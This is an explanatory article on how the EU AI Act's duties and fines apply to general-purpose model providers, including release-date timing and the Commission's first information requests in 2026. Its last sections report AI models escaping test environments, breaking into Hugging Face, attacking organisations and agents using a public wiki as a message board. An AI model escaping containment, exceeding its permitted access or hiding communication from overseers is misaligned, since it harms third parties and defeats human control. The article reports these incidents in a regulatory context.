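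The recital does not explain why the fines came a year after the duties. One likely reason is that the Commission had to set up a supervisor first. Its question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, mentions the structures and skills that the AI Office developed to prepare for August 2026.

The start date for these fines is much less disputable than the start date for fines for breaking the bans. Article 101 lets the Commission impose them directly, so no national parliament has to pass a law first. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers both began on 2 August 2026, whereas for the bans there was a gap between investigation and fines.

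### What providers must do

Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

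Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The 2024 text presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

Providers of these models must notify the European Commission. Under Article 55, they must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to the Commission, those risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

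### What the Commission can do

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, describes the Commission's four main powers. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The measures range from reducing a risk to withdrawing or recalling the model. Before ordering a measure, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue, in which the company may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

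The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros therefore faces a fine of at most 600 million euros.

Small companies face higher maximum fines under the rules for general-purpose models than under the bans, because the 2024 text of Article 101 has no lower ceiling for them. A start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros could in theory be fined up to 15 million euros for breaching a model provider's duties, but no more than 700,000 euros for breaching a ban. The Commission must, however, keep any fine on a model provider proportionate.

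The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the duties. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has ordered.

### The year without fines

The European Commission said that providers "must comply with their obligations" during the year from August 2025. It also reported that most of the relevant providers of advanced models had signed the code and were carrying it out. The AI Office gathered information from these companies and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks about how they assess and reduce risks. It planned to continue these talks after August 2026 as its "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

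Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives a similar account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calling the supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative".

Cooperation did not lead to full compliance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August 2026) reported that many AI developers had given only cursory information about their training data, or none. Some may have been within the law, because providers of older models have more time to comply.

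### Three release dates compared

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A model's release date therefore determines when its provider must comply and when the Commission can first fine the provider for a breach.

| Release on the EU market | Duties bind from | Earliest fine for breaching them |
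|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| October 2025 | Release in October 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | Release in September 2026 | Release in September 2026 |

Only the provider of the October 2025 model has a period with duties but no fines, which lasts about ten months. If it has still not published a training summary in August 2026, the Commission can fine it for the continuing breach. But suppose it reported a serious incident in March 2026 that it should have reported in January. That breach ended before August, so a fine for it would probably conflict with the rule against retroactive penalties, just as a fine for using banned software in March 2025 would.

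For the September 2026 model, the Commission has the power to fine the company from the first day, but an actual fine would take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

The March 2025 model has the latest deadline for compliance, although its provider was the only one of the three with a product on the market when the reports about fines appeared. If the provider updates the model in 2026, it could disagree with the Commission about whether the update is a new model, which would have to comply immediately.

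The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not move these dates. The European Commission's summary of the amendments gives new dates for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models.

### Information requests about older models

It is unsettled whether the provider of the March 2025 model could be fined before August 2027 for refusing to answer the Commission's questions about it. The case for an earlier fine is that Article 101 makes failure to answer a separate ground for a fine, and that both that article and the Commission's power to ask have applied since 2 August 2026. On this view, the time Article 111(3) gives companies to bring old models into compliance does not excuse them from answering the Commission.

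However, Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and makes no exception for the duty to answer the Commission's requests. In addition, the Commission may request only the documentation that the Act requires and information it needs to assess compliance. Until August 2027, the provider need not have drawn up that documentation, and the Commission has little compliance to assess.

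The Commission would therefore find it hard to defend fining a company for not handing over documents that the company did not yet have to write. It could much more easily defend a fine for lying about a model's release date to gain the extra two years, because it needs the true date to know which duties apply.

Even for newer models, a first refusal may not be enough for a fine. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request "is finable on its own". But Euractiv reported that the Commission would respond to silence with a second request, and that a company would risk a fine only then. Mätzler gives the title of the first requests as "Simple request for information", which also suggests that a first refusal may not lead to a fine. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple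 request, but it can fine a refusal only after demanding the information by formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act does not make this distinction.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had first used its new powers that week.

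More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, which Virkkunen said went to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal enquiries. A smaller group received questions about security, but the Commission has not published how many companies were in it. Cornelißen says more than 30 providers received formal requests and does not divide them by topic, but also quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, describing the same two sets of questions.

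The security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen asked how they prevented people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer questions on their duties under Article 55.

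Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had written to only some providers because it had already been in close contact with others for months. In September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a formal request.

Regnier was blunter about the Commission's powers on 11 September, when he answered a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents. He told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen called this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission did not follow the warning with a recall.

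### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents that happened while the companies were testing their own models and became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

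On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Citing Euronews, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) added that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. "Investigating" does not necessarily mean that the Commission had opened a formal proceeding, because it can request information without one.

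In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirmed the requests. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions.

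One of two legal obstacles to a fine over these incidents is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October. The outcome may depend largely on whether the company had already released the model involved, which would make the exemption harder to invoke.

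The other obstacle is that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened before 2 August 2026, the date the Commission's power to impose fines under Article 101 began. The Commission would have a stronger case over conduct after that date, such as a continuing failure to manage the risk, a misleading answer to its questions or a late incident report.

Timing already matters in another OpenAI case, in which its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the case for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September.

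In an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), produced with Reuters, reported the news the same day. But the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceeding against either company, and no fine under Article 101 was publicly known.
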